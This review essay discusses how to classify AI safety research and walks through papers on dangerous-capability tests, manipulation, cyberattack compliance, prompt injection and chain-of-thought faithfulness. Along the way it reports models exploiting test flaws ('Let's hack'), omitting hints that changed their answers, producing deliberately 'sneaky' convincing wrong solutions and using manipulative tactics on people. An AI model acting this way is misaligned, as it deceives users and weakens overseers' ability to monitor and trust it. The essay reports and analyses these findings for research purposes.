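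Delaney and colleagues see this risk in the work of METR, an organisation that tests whether AI agents could copy themselves and survive without human help. Its methods might help people build better agents. A published test also gives developers a target, and researchers make faster progress when they can see a score go up. Someone who wants a dangerous model could also train one on the test questions.

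The main reply is that developers can't make responsible decisions without these tests. Shevlane and colleagues set out how the results should affect those decisions. Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller models for early signs of danger. Worrying results may lead it to change the training method, train a weaker model or stop. Before release, the developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model, which restrictions to apply and how well to protect it from theft. Testing continues after release because users find new applications and developers add new tools.

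Companies and governments have since adopted parts of this scheme. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies that tie precautions to evaluation results, and the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of some general-purpose models. These rules depend on researchers developing good tests.

A weak test can be worse than none if it gives people false confidence. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to design tests their models will pass, and that outside testers may do the same to win business. They therefore think it might be useful for governments and philanthropists to fund evaluations even if companies already do a lot of them. So a high count of papers in this area is not good evidence that it needs no more funding.

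The dual-use problem is a strong reason for evaluators to be careful about what they publish, but a weaker reason to leave evaluations out of a count of safety research, because measuring a danger is usually a different contribution from increasing it. However, a paper whose main result is a better way to build agents is capabilities research, even if the researchers demonstrated it on dangerous tasks.

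### Narrow and broad classes of evaluation

Delaney and colleagues' safety evaluation class covers dangerous capabilities and harmful tendencies that bear on large-scale risks. They leave out the many evaluations for stereotypes, hate speech and privacy violations. Strauss and colleagues' "Testing and Evaluation" class is much broader and includes performance benchmarking, auditing and work on keeping models "robust to minor changes". They put adversarial attacks in their privacy and security class, so a company's robustness papers may be split between the two classes, and neither total shows how much robustness work there is.

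The breadth of this class affects one of Strauss and colleagues' main findings, that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Delaney and colleagues' 11% for safety evaluations doesn't contradict this finding, because a new test of general performance could count in one review and not in the other. Strauss and colleagues also began their search for safety papers with keywords that included "evaluation", "testing" and "benchmarking". The keywords matched about half of their generative AI papers, so the decision about which were safety papers depended mostly on the language model they used afterwards.

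Even reviews by people close to the safety field can include general tests of ability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 papers under "capability evals" and 5 that measure progress towards human-level generality, compared with 6 on weapons of mass destruction. Including general tests can be justified, since knowing how fast AI is improving helps people prepare. But counting all these papers together makes it impossible to tell how much work went into measuring danger.

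The results also depend on where a reviewer searches. Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations among 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences. Companies often report such tests in system cards or model cards, which accompany new models and don't appear in conference proceedings. Strauss and colleagues collected material from the OpenAI and Anthropic websites but excluded system cards. So a company could test every new model for dangerous capabilities and still show almost no papers in this area.

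### Google DeepMind's evaluations

Google's *Gemini* (2023), the report on its first Gemini models, shows how easily a count can miss such work. The report is mainly about capabilities, but one part describes tests for dangerous ones:

- In computer security, the models solved various entry-level challenges but struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning.
- Agents built on the models were not close to succeeding at most tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves.
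- Without hints, the models generally failed to notice opportunities to change the computer systems around them.
- In conversations with human participants, researchers tested whether the models could persuade or deceive.

These results are now of historical interest, but the classification problem remains. A reviewer who judges each document by its main subject will exclude the report and the evaluations it contains.

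In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a separate paper on dangerous-capability evaluations. According to Strauss and colleagues, they rated persuasion the highest of the risks they examined, above cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. A paper like this fits Delaney and colleagues' narrow class well. The Gemini report deals with similar dangers, so the difference between the two lies partly in how the company chose to publish them.

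*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extends Google DeepMind's work on persuasion. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias, whereas rational persuasion relies on facts and sound arguments. The study involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, personal finance and health.

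Participants gave an opinion and then received one-sided information about the subject. About a third read it on cards. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to use manipulative tactics. The rest talked to the same model, but this time it had a hidden aim to persuade them, was not told to manipulate them, and was told not to deceive them. The researchers then recorded whether people had changed their minds and whether they would act, for instance by giving up part of a small bonus.

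The study measured both the model's ability to manipulate and its tendency to do so. When the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, 30.3% of its responses in the policy conversations contained at least one. Without those instructions the figure was 8.8%, but the model still had a hidden aim, so this is not a rate for ordinary use.

More manipulation did not reliably change more people's minds. In the policy studies, the model was more effective than the cards with or without instructions to manipulate, and the difference between the two versions was not significant. In the health studies, the version without those instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views. A developer who counted only manipulative tactics would therefore get a poor estimate of their effect.

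This paper belongs in a narrow class of safety evaluations. It names a harm, tests a general model, and explains the methods behind results that Google reported in the Gemini 3 Pro model card. One objection to including it is that the harms in the experiment were tiny. Akbulut and colleagues reply that causing serious harm in a study would be unethical, and that small effects on many people could do large-scale damage to society. That reply seems good enough to include the paper, though a reviewer interested only in catastrophes might disagree.

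### Meta's CyberSecEval and Llama Guard

Meta's security tests are harder to classify because they combine several kinds of measurement. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) tested seven models from Meta and OpenAI. On average, the models suggested insecure code in 30% of test cases and complied with 53% of requests to help with cyberattacks.

The compliance test measures a harmful tendency. The insecure code test looks more like quality control for a programming assistant, but the models that were better at coding tended to suggest more insecure code. If that pattern held more widely, ordinary progress wouldn't solve the problem, which would strengthen the case for counting work on it as safety research under an effect rule. Seven models from 2023 are too few to establish this. The paper counts as safety research under a broad definition, and barely qualifies under a narrow one because of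 the compliance test.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) extended the tests to eight risks. Four of these concern harm to outsiders, and the tests for them are dangerous-capability evaluations. In one test, volunteers attempted hacking exercises with help from Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest model. They did not do significantly better than with search engines alone, but success varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects. Another test measured how well models wrote deceptive messages. For Llama 3, the researchers used versions without safety training so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do.

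The other four risks concern developers and users. They include insecure code, which the models suggested in 31% of the relevant tests, and prompt injection, where text a model reads contains instructions meant to take control of it. Llama 3 405B failed 22% of the prompt injection tests, which measure robustness in a general model. The remaining tests check whether models go along with malicious requests, so they measure tendencies.

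*CYBERSECEVAL 3* should count as safety research even under a narrow definition. Half of its tests measure whether a model could help someone attack others, and Meta ran the tests to support the development of Llama 3. Safety evaluations is the best fit for the paper's main area, with robustness as a secondary area if the scheme allows one. Meta also released all the tests it could run without manual work, which lets outsiders check the results but also gives other developers tests to optimize for.

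Llama Guard is a safeguard, so it fits neither robustness nor evaluations very well. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to label user requests and chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Developers can use the labels to block a request or a reply. On two public benchmarks, the model matched or outperformed the content moderation tools then available.

Llama Guard clearly counts as safety research under a broad definition. It reduces harmful output without changing the chatbot's own abilities, so a capability gain is unlikely to be mistaken for a safety gain. The case is much weaker under a definition limited to large-scale harm. Of the 13,997 prompts in the training and test data, 166 (about 1%) were in the category for guns and illegal weapons, which includes biological and chemical weapons. Criminal planning had 3,915 and violence and hate had 1,750.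 Inan and colleagues describe the categories as covering legal and policy risks for developers, and both of its benchmarks measure general content moderation.

Developers can give Llama Guard new categories, so it might be useful against more serious dangers. That is a reason to count later papers that test it against those dangers. Wan and colleagues, for example, found that a newer version, Llama Guard 3, reduced the number of cyberattack requests that models complied with. A strict reviewer could reasonably include that paper and exclude the original Llama Guard paper.

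### Questions to ask of a paper

A coder, meaning the person who assigns each paper to a category, can settle most of these cases with three questions.

1. What decision does the result inform? A safety evaluation should help someone decide whether to train, release, restrict or protect a model. For work on robustness, the decision may be which safeguard to use. If the result only helps customers choose the best model or developers raise a score, the paper is probably a capability benchmark. The abstract may not give the answer, so it is worth checking whether the company used the test in a model card.

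2. Does the paper name the harm? It should be possible to tell who could be hurt and how. Words such as "unsafe" or "trustworthy" are too vague. But the coder shouldn't insist that the abstract mention harm to a social group or to particular people. By Silva and Oduro's measure, which excludes general references to harmful content or catastrophic risk, only 7% of safety abstracts on adversarial robustness mention harm to people, and 22% of those on red-teaming do. Help with a weapon or a cyberattack should be specific enough.

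3. Does the method apply to general models? The authors' hope that it will is weak evidence. The coder should look for a test on a language model or a similarly general system.

Naming a serious harm, testing a general model or informing a decision about release is not enough on its own to make a paper safety research. A study of whether a driverless car recognises pedestrians in snow names a serious harm and informs a decision about release, but it tests a specialised system, so a narrow definition would treat it as reliability research. A new set of difficult programming problems may apply to every general model, but it is a capability benchmark if the paper names no harm and the problems serve only to rank models. A test of whether an agent can copy itself to another server can meet all three criteria. It then counts as a safety evaluation, and the coder can also mark it as dual-use if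 the researchers had to build a better agent to run it.

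## Studies of whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. People read it to find out why a model gave an answer, but this works only if the text reflects what produced the answer. Studies that test this are a kind of evaluation, but they usually use quiz questions instead of testing for a particular harm. Their results can also help explain why models answer better after reasoning in writing. It is therefore often unclear whether such a study is safety research and, if so, what kind.

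### Changing the reasoning or the question

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested several ways written reasoning could be unfaithful. Nobody can directly observe the process that produces an answer, so they altered the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Most of their experiments used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

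- Cutting the reasoning short. The team made the model answer after none, some or all of its sentences. If it gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four probably made no difference.
- Inserting a mistake. Another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the tested model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the team changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and picked a wrong option, which suggests that it was using the written steps.
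- Paraphrasing. Another model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss.

Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly changed accuracy. The team also replaced it with rows of dots, which gave the model extra computation but no content, and found no gain. The effect of cutting the reasoning short varied much more. In the table, reliance is roughly the average chance that shortening the reasoning changes the model's answer.

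| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Reliance on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, and accuracy fell on HellaSwag. So how much a model relies on its reasoning differs from how accurate it is, and a paper can measure either one alone.

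A model's reliance on its written reasoning is only indirect evidence that the reasoning is faithful. Lanham and colleagues designed each test to rule out one way reasoning could be unfaithful, and they acknowledge that there may be others they did not consider. They also found that on seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. A larger model can more often answer without the written steps, so it may need them less.

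Other researchers change the question instead of the reasoning. They ask it once as it stands and once with a hint, such as a remark that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. If a hint changes 200 out of 1,000 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of those 200 cases, the disclosure rate is 15%, because the 800 unchanged answers don't count.

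Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used hints to test reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the models disclosed the hints in only 1–20% of cases.

A model that rarely discloses the hints it uses may still need the rest of its written reasoning to reach its answers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) took cases that had failed a hint test, replaced the reasoning with three dots, and counted the reasoning as faithful on this second test if the answer changed. Reasoning that fails the first test for omitting the hint can therefore pass the second. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, conclude that no single test catches every kind of unfaithfulness and recommend that companies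 report results from several.

### Results from 2026

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies a language model that doesn't write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as most do. Instead, DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly. Between revisions it also passes on lists of numbers that people can't read, so some of its reasoning might never appear as text.

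Engels and colleagues calculated the model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a state a person can interpret. If the lists of numbers are uninterpretable, the estimated upper limit on this depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, assuming 48 revisions. The model normally makes 12 to 16. When the team restricted the lists to information about the few most likely tokens at each position, the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. If people can interpret those tokens, the ratio falls to 1.1. Many of the tokens were guesses at the final text, which supports the assumption that people can interpret them.

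Engels and colleagues also tested monitorability, or how well a reader of the reasoning can tell what the model is doing. They found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as Gemma 4, but warn that this may not hold for later models with different designs or training.

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to Davies and Bearman, the card also suggests that Astra's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios.

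As with dangerous-capability tests, a count that leaves out system cards will miss some faithfulness results. Anthropic also reports scores for unfaithful reasoning in its system cards. Google DeepMind doesn't report faithfulness tests systematically in its safety framework reports, but Davies and Bearman note that it has addressed the subject in separate research. Leaving out system cards could therefore make DeepMind look more active in this area than its competitors.

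### One paper, several areas

Delaney and colleagues discuss written reasoning under "honest AI", which covers whether AI systems accurately communicate their beliefs and reasoning, and cite Lanham and colleagues there. That is a reasonable place for the 2023 paper, but a reviewer could also call it interpretability because it investigates how a model reaches its answers, or evaluation because it tests a model's behaviour. It is also relevant to oversight, because people may rely on the reasoning to supervise the model. The DiffusionGemma paper is harder to place because it uses interpretability methods to study the model's internal states and then tests how useful the reasoning is to a monitor. Each paper gets only one area, and "honest AI" has just three papers, so adding or removing one changes its total by a third.

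A method that makes reasoning easier to check can also make a model more accurate, so a reviewer may be unsure whether a paper about it counts as safety research. Two OpenAI papers illustrate this.

### Rewarding correct steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of training a reward model to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Outcome supervision trains the model on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on whether each step is right. For process supervision, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The process-supervised model scores a solution by estimating the probability that each step is correct and multiplying those probabilities. A solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be correct, scores 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

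To compare the reward models, the team had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem. They took the solution that each reward model scored highest and used a program to check its final answer. With process supervision, the answer was right for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On newer exam questions in mathematics and science, the answer was right 72.9% of the time with process supervision and 63.8% with outcome supervision.

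Lightman and colleagues present process supervision as progress on alignment. A model trained only on outcomes can be rewarded for reaching the right answer through bad reasoning, whereas process supervision rewards steps that people have approved. Because process supervision also improved performance, they say it has a "negative alignment tax", unlike InstructGPT, for which Ouyang and colleagues reported a loss in performance.

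The same improvement can also support classifying the paper as capabilities research. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) surveys techniques for improving existing models. It includes Lightman and colleagues' process supervision method and lists its gain over outcome supervision as about 8%.

### Making solutions easier to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied legibility, or how easily a person or another trusted system can check a solution. When they trained a model only to answer school mathematics problems correctly, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

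As a remedy, the team trained two models in alternating rounds. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The team prompted a larger model, the prover, to play one of two roles. It earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when playing the helpful role, and for incorrect solutions that did so when playing the "sneaky" role. These incorrect solutions then became training examples for the next verifier.

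Over successive rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and contractors judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to check as those from before training, but were correct much more often. The model was still less accurate than one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The method made the original model more accurate, but the other training method improved accuracy further, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen that one. This makes the paper a better candidate for safety research under an effect rule than *Let's Verify Step by Step*, where the method that Lightman and colleagues consider safer was also more accurate.

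Delaney's team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assign provisional categories to papers, and it labelled Kirchner and colleagues' paper as mechanistic interpretability. When Arthur Conmy objected in the comments under Stein-Perlman's post, Delaney replied that GPT-4o's labels were not final and that the team had filed the paper under "enhancing human feedback". That category seems better, because Kirchner and colleagues didn't examine the inside of the model. They also distinguish legibility from explainability. An explanation describes how the model reasoned, correctly or not, while a legible solution lets a reader check the result, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it".

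### Reasons to count faithfulness research, and reasons not to

The most direct argument for inclusion is that people who supervise AI systems rely on what the systems write. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make this argument in a joint paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations. (Its two first authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so a first-author rule would credit the paper to none of those companies.)

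"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons why reading a model's reasoning can reveal harmful plans. The first is that models often write such plans down even when they don't need to. For example, when a model exploited a flaw in a test, its reasoning sometimes included phrases such as "Let's hack". The second is that models have to write down some of their reasoning when a task is hard enough. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed series of layers. Results from a late layer can reach an earlier one only through text the model has already written, so any long chain of reasoning must pass through the text at some point.

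Korbak and colleagues don't claim that a model's written reasoning contains everything relevant. They see tests of faithfulness as a proxy for monitorability, and point out that most use simple questions and don't show whether a model had to write out its reasoning or just tended to. They still want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A faithfulness study could inform those decisions even if its questions are about algebra. OpenAI seems to agree that monitorability matters, since its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra calls preserving it "a core goal" of its research programme.

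The argument for excluding these studies is that researchers have reasons besides safety to study written reasoning. Written reasoning often makes answers more accurate, and understanding why may help researchers build better models. Lanham and colleagues' experiment with rows of dots tests one explanation for this gain, and it would fit just as well in a paper unrelated to safety. Delaney and colleagues point out that honest systems would be more useful in areas such as healthcare, which also gives companies a commercial reason to do this work.

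These objections would be stronger if models automatically became more faithful as they became more capable, since a funder could then leave the problem to ordinary progress. Lanham and colleagues found that more capable models were less faithful on most of their tasks, but later evidence is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites another study, of 12 models, in which training method predicted faithfulness better than size did. Developers' training choices seem to affect faithfulness a good deal, so it makes sense to count research that measures those effects as safety research.

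### A test based on what the researchers measured

A coder can check whether each paper measures or improves the match between a model's stated and actual reasoning, or only its answers. Evidence of a match has to come from something other than the quality of the text, such as whether the answer changes when researchers edit the written reasoning. Correct steps followed by a correct answer are not enough, because the model may have reached the answer some other way.

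A paper can pass this test even if it also improves accuracy. Researchers can use measures of faithfulness to train models as well as to test them, as *Position* (2026) points out. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, who worked outside the frontier companies, did something similar. Their model writes several chains of thought and answers for the same question. Leaving aside an adjustment for the answer's length, each chain of thought earns the reward

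log P(answer given its own reasoning) − log(average P(answer given each chain of thought))

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average over all four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer had a probability of 0.8 after every chain of thought, the reward would be 0. A chain of thought therefore gets a positive reward only if it helps to predict the particular answer that followed it.

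In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write shorter reasoning, which lowered its monitorability score. Their method then recovered 56% of the loss on difficult science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Accuracy on two other sets of questions stayed the same or improved. The paper passes the test because the researchers measured changes in the reasoning separately from accuracy and found that faithfulness rose along with monitorability.

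The table applies the test to the main papers in this section.

| Paper | Main measurement or contribution | Does it measure or improve the match? | Suggested decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | How answers change when the reasoning changes | Yes | Count |
| Anthropic's 2025 hint study | Whether the reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer | Yes | Count |
| Engels and colleagues | How much computation bypasses interpretable states | Yes, indirectly | Count |
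| Anwar and colleagues | How informative the reasoning is about the answer | Yes | Count, but not for a frontier company |
| Lightman and colleagues | How often the chosen solution has the right final answer | No | Exclude under a narrow definition, and mark as dual-use |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Accuracy, and how well people can check solutions | No | Count as oversight |
| Korbak and colleagues | An argument for studying and preserving monitorability | No measurement | Count as oversight |

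Excluding *Let's Verify Step by Step* is the most debatable of these decisions. A reviewer who goes by stated purpose would probably include it, and process supervision may well make reasoning easier for people to follow. But Lightman and colleagues didn't test whether the steps reflected how the model reached its answers. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning directly might make it less faithful, though they think it could also make models reason more safely. A later paper should count as safety research if it shows that process supervision makes written steps more faithful.

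Kirchner and colleagues' paper also fails the test, but there is another reason to include it. They measured whether people with very little time could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. This is a small-scale version of supervising a system whose work people can't fully check, so the paper belongs with debate and weak-to-strong generalization in the oversight group of human feedback research.

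## Sorting papers into categories and weighting them

After a reviewer decides which papers count as safety research, the category scheme determines which gaps can appear. A company may have studied a subject several times and still show no papers in that category, because each one was filed under a different category. Readers can see how this happens in the study by Strauss and colleagues, which defines its categories and has public code and data.

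### From 9,439 papers to eight categories

Strauss and colleagues built their dataset in four steps.

1. They searched the OpenAlex database for papers by the five companies and six universities whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" or "foundation model". They added research from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, all of which they treated as generative AI research. This gave 9,439 papers.
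2. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 23 safety keywords. Some of these are fairly specific, such as "interpretability". Others, such as "control", "risk" and "evaluation", turn up in abstracts about almost anything. Roughly half of the papers passed.
3. An OpenAI language model judged whether each remaining paper was really about safety and reliability, which left 1,178, or one in eight of the original papers.
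4. The model put each of the 1,178 papers into one of eight categories and gave a reason for its choice. It worked from titles and abstracts, and the dataset lacked abstracts for 92 papers.

Missing keywords are more of a problem than broad ones, because a paper that the screen removes never reaches the model. The list omits "sycophancy" (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), "persuasion", "hallucination" and "jailbreak". Most abstracts on these subjects probably contain "evaluation" or "risk" anyway, but any papers lost would mainly be on the behavioural topics that Strauss and colleagues later described as neglected.

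The reliability of the labels is also hard to judge. The working paper identifies the classifier as three different models in different places (o3-mini, o4-mini and 4o-mini). It reports no comparison with labels assigned by people or a second model, of the kind Silva and Oduro made.

| Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Benchmarks, audits and tests of a model's abilities, risks and flaws |
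| Alignment (pre-deployment) | Making models functional, helpful and harmless; deception, power-seeking and reward hacking |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Effects of products in use; addictiveness, persuasiveness and sycophancy; misuse for commercial gain |
| Ethics and bias | Systemic bias and harm to marginalised groups |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Risks from autonomous agents and from interactions between them |
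| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models behave and reach decisions |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards, disclosure and the running of institutions |
| Privacy and security | Attacks, misuse by bad actors, privacy violations and theft of models |

### What the categories showed

Strauss and colleagues found that company research was increasingly concentrated in two categories, alignment and testing and evaluation. The companies consistently gave low priority to policy and governance and to post-deployment risks. Ethics and bias had become a subject for universities. Research on agents was notably absent, but the data end in March 2025, so this may have changed.

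They attribute the pattern partly to commercial pressure and partly to the influence of people worried about existential risk, who tend to see the danger in the model itself and not in the product built around it. They think companies would probably need legal protection before sharing data with outside researchers. The 2026 journal version reports the same main findings from the same papers, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

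The concentration on alignment and testing is probably partly real, since companies had strong reasons to work on both by 2025. But the category scheme may exaggerate it, because the eight categories mix a paper's subject with the stage of a product's life it concerns. Most categories describe only the subject, but "post-deployment risks and model traits" also describes a stage, and the full name of the "alignment" category includes "pre-deployment". A paper about a problem that users experience but that training causes fits both categories, yet it can be assigned to only one.

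Sycophancy is one such problem. Strauss and colleagues list it under post-deployment traits, but papers on it often trace it to training. A 2023 Anthropic paper they cite found that people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Another Anthropic paper treats sycophancy as a mild case of a model learning to exploit badly specified rewards, and the scheme puts reward hacking under alignment. A classifier that reads either abstract has good reason to choose alignment.

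Strauss and colleagues report that several papers on sycophancy and persuasion, some of them well cited, ended up in alignment and other categories, which left fewer papers in the post-deployment category. They therefore searched for these papers separately.

The post-deployment total probably leaves out some testing papers too. Strauss and colleagues asked two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, how many of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with problems after release, for instance by studying users or monitoring live systems. The answers ranged from about 15% to 35%, with many papers left unclassified. The researchers take this as evidence that most testing happens before release, which seems fair. But at those rates, a company with 40 testing papers might have between 6 and 14 about deployment, and none would appear in the post-deployment total.

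Some of the shift away from ethics and bias could be a change in how companies describe the work. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality, to be fixed in training. If so, a company paper on making a model less prejudiced may well be filed under alignment, which includes making models harmless. Someone with the dataset could check by searching the alignment papers for words such as "stereotype" and "discrimination".

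### Where the 4% comes from

The study's best-known figure is that only 4% of company papers deal with high-risk uses and effects of AI, compared with 6% of university papers. These percentages come from eight separate keyword searches over all the generative AI papers, including those the model had not classed as safety research. They are easily mistaken for the size of the post-deployment category.

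| Search | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

These counts are fractional. Strauss and colleagues report totals of 217 university papers and 67 company papers, slightly less than the column sums, perhaps because some papers match two searches. The 67 company papers are 4.4% of the companies' 1,527 generative AI papers.

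The searches return papers that have little to do with risk. Any paper with "financial" in its abstract matches, including one that presents a better model for reading company accounts. Only 18% of the finance papers were classed as safety research. The searches also miss relevant papers. The medical search uses terms for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it could miss a study of how a chatbot advises "patients". The behavioural search includes "addictive" and "persuasive" but has no term for companionship or emotional dependence. Strauss and colleagues report that none of the behavioural papers covered relationships between people and chatbots, but their search would have found such a paper only if it contained one of the other terms.

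It isn't clear whether these errors make the 4% figure too high or too low. Comparing companies with universities is more informative, because both groups went through the same searches. Universities have about 2.3 generative AI papers for every one from a company. On medicine and misinformation the ratio is at least six to one, so companies do seem to publish relatively little on those subjects. On behaviour it is 2.7 to one, which is close to the overall ratio but based on only six company papers. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, it is 1.2 to one. This means accuracy makes up about twice as large a share of company papers as of university papers, even though the study lists hallucinations as a research gap. Both groups may still need to do more.

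People tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat a figure like this. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same team, states that only 4% of generative AI papers "address real-world deployment impacts". That figure covers only company papers, and including the university papers would raise it to nearly 6%. The search for eight groups of keywords is also a rough way to identify research on deployment, since a paper could study deployment in schools, courts or customer service without matching any of the keywords.

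### One label or several

Strauss and colleagues gave each paper a single label, as Delaney and colleagues did. The categories therefore add up to the total, so a reader can describe a company's portfolio without counting any paper twice. However, a subject can disappear from the counts if it usually appears alongside a more popular one.

How a reviewer weights papers that fit more than one category can matter a lot. Suppose a company has 20 safety papers. Ten are only about alignment, and six are only about testing. The other four are about sycophancy, and the reviewer considers them mainly alignment research but also relevant to post-deployment risks.

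| Method | Alignment | Testing | Post-deployment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 14 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| Several equal labels | 14 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| One paper split equally between its labels | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Main label, with secondary labels | 14 | 6 | 0, plus 4 secondary | 20, plus 4 secondary |

If each paper gets one label, the reviewer would report that the company does nothing on post-deployment risks. If a paper can have several equal labels, the four papers are counted under post-deployment risks, but the category totals add up to 24 and the percentages to 120%. A reader who mistakes labels for papers will think the company wrote more than it did. Splitting each paper between its categories keeps the sum at 20, but the post-deployment total of 2 is hard to interpret because it could mean two whole papers or four halves.

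The best method depends partly on the question. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) maps 15,934 papers on language models to 14 kinds of ability, partly to find out which abilities researchers study together. That requires allowing more than one label per paper. Overlaps can matter for safety research too, because a funder may want to know whether anyone is combining interpretability with evaluations.

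Roytburg and Miller's dataset includes 609 papers that mix safety and ethics. If a reviewer had to put each of them in one category, the safety total could be anything from 2,874 to 3,483, a difference of 21%. The choice matters even more when classifying people. Among authors with at least two papers in the dataset, 51% had a mixed record, so labeling each author as either safety or ethics would misdescribe about half of them.

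Another possibility is to classify papers on two separate scales instead of using one list of categories. Oh, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Literature Landscape of Government, Academic, and Industry Efforts*, classified 54,628 AI papers by the level of organisation they addressed, from the AI model up to the mission or business that depends on it, and by the stage of a system's life, following a standard used by engineers. They found that only 16.8% of the papers dealt with trustworthiness, reliability or security, and that virtually all of these were about algorithms and their implementation. None dealt substantively with keeping a whole mission going under adverse conditions. The two-scale design is useful regardless, but a reader may want to ask whether AI researchers would describe mission-level work in the same terms, since the subject comes from defence engineering and the report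 recommends a particular method for filling the gap.

Company safety papers could be classified on two scales, one for the subject and one for whether the researchers studied a model before release or a system in use. A paper on sycophancy in laboratory conversations would be "alignment, before release", and a study of how sycophancy affects paying customers would be "alignment, in use". This scheme would have tested the main claim of Strauss and colleagues more directly than their eight categories could, because it would have recorded a stage for every paper, whatever its subject.

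For most reviews, a main label with secondary ones seems the best compromise. The main labels add up to the number of papers, and the reviewer can check the secondary labels before declaring an area empty. In the example, "no main papers and four secondary papers on post-deployment risks" is much more accurate than zero. However, some coders may add a secondary label whenever an abstract mentions a subject, while others hardly ever add one. It helps to require that the paper report a result on the secondary subject, and to measure agreement on main and secondary labels separately, since the secondary ones are likely to be less consistent.

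### Whole papers and shares of papers

The next decision is how much weight to give each paper. Strauss and colleagues report their totals both with every paper counted as one and with fractional counting.

| Papers | Counted whole | Counted fractionally | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, safety | 383 | 255 | 67% |
| University, safety | 795 | 438 | 55% |
| Company, other generative AI | 2,157 | 1,272 | 59% |
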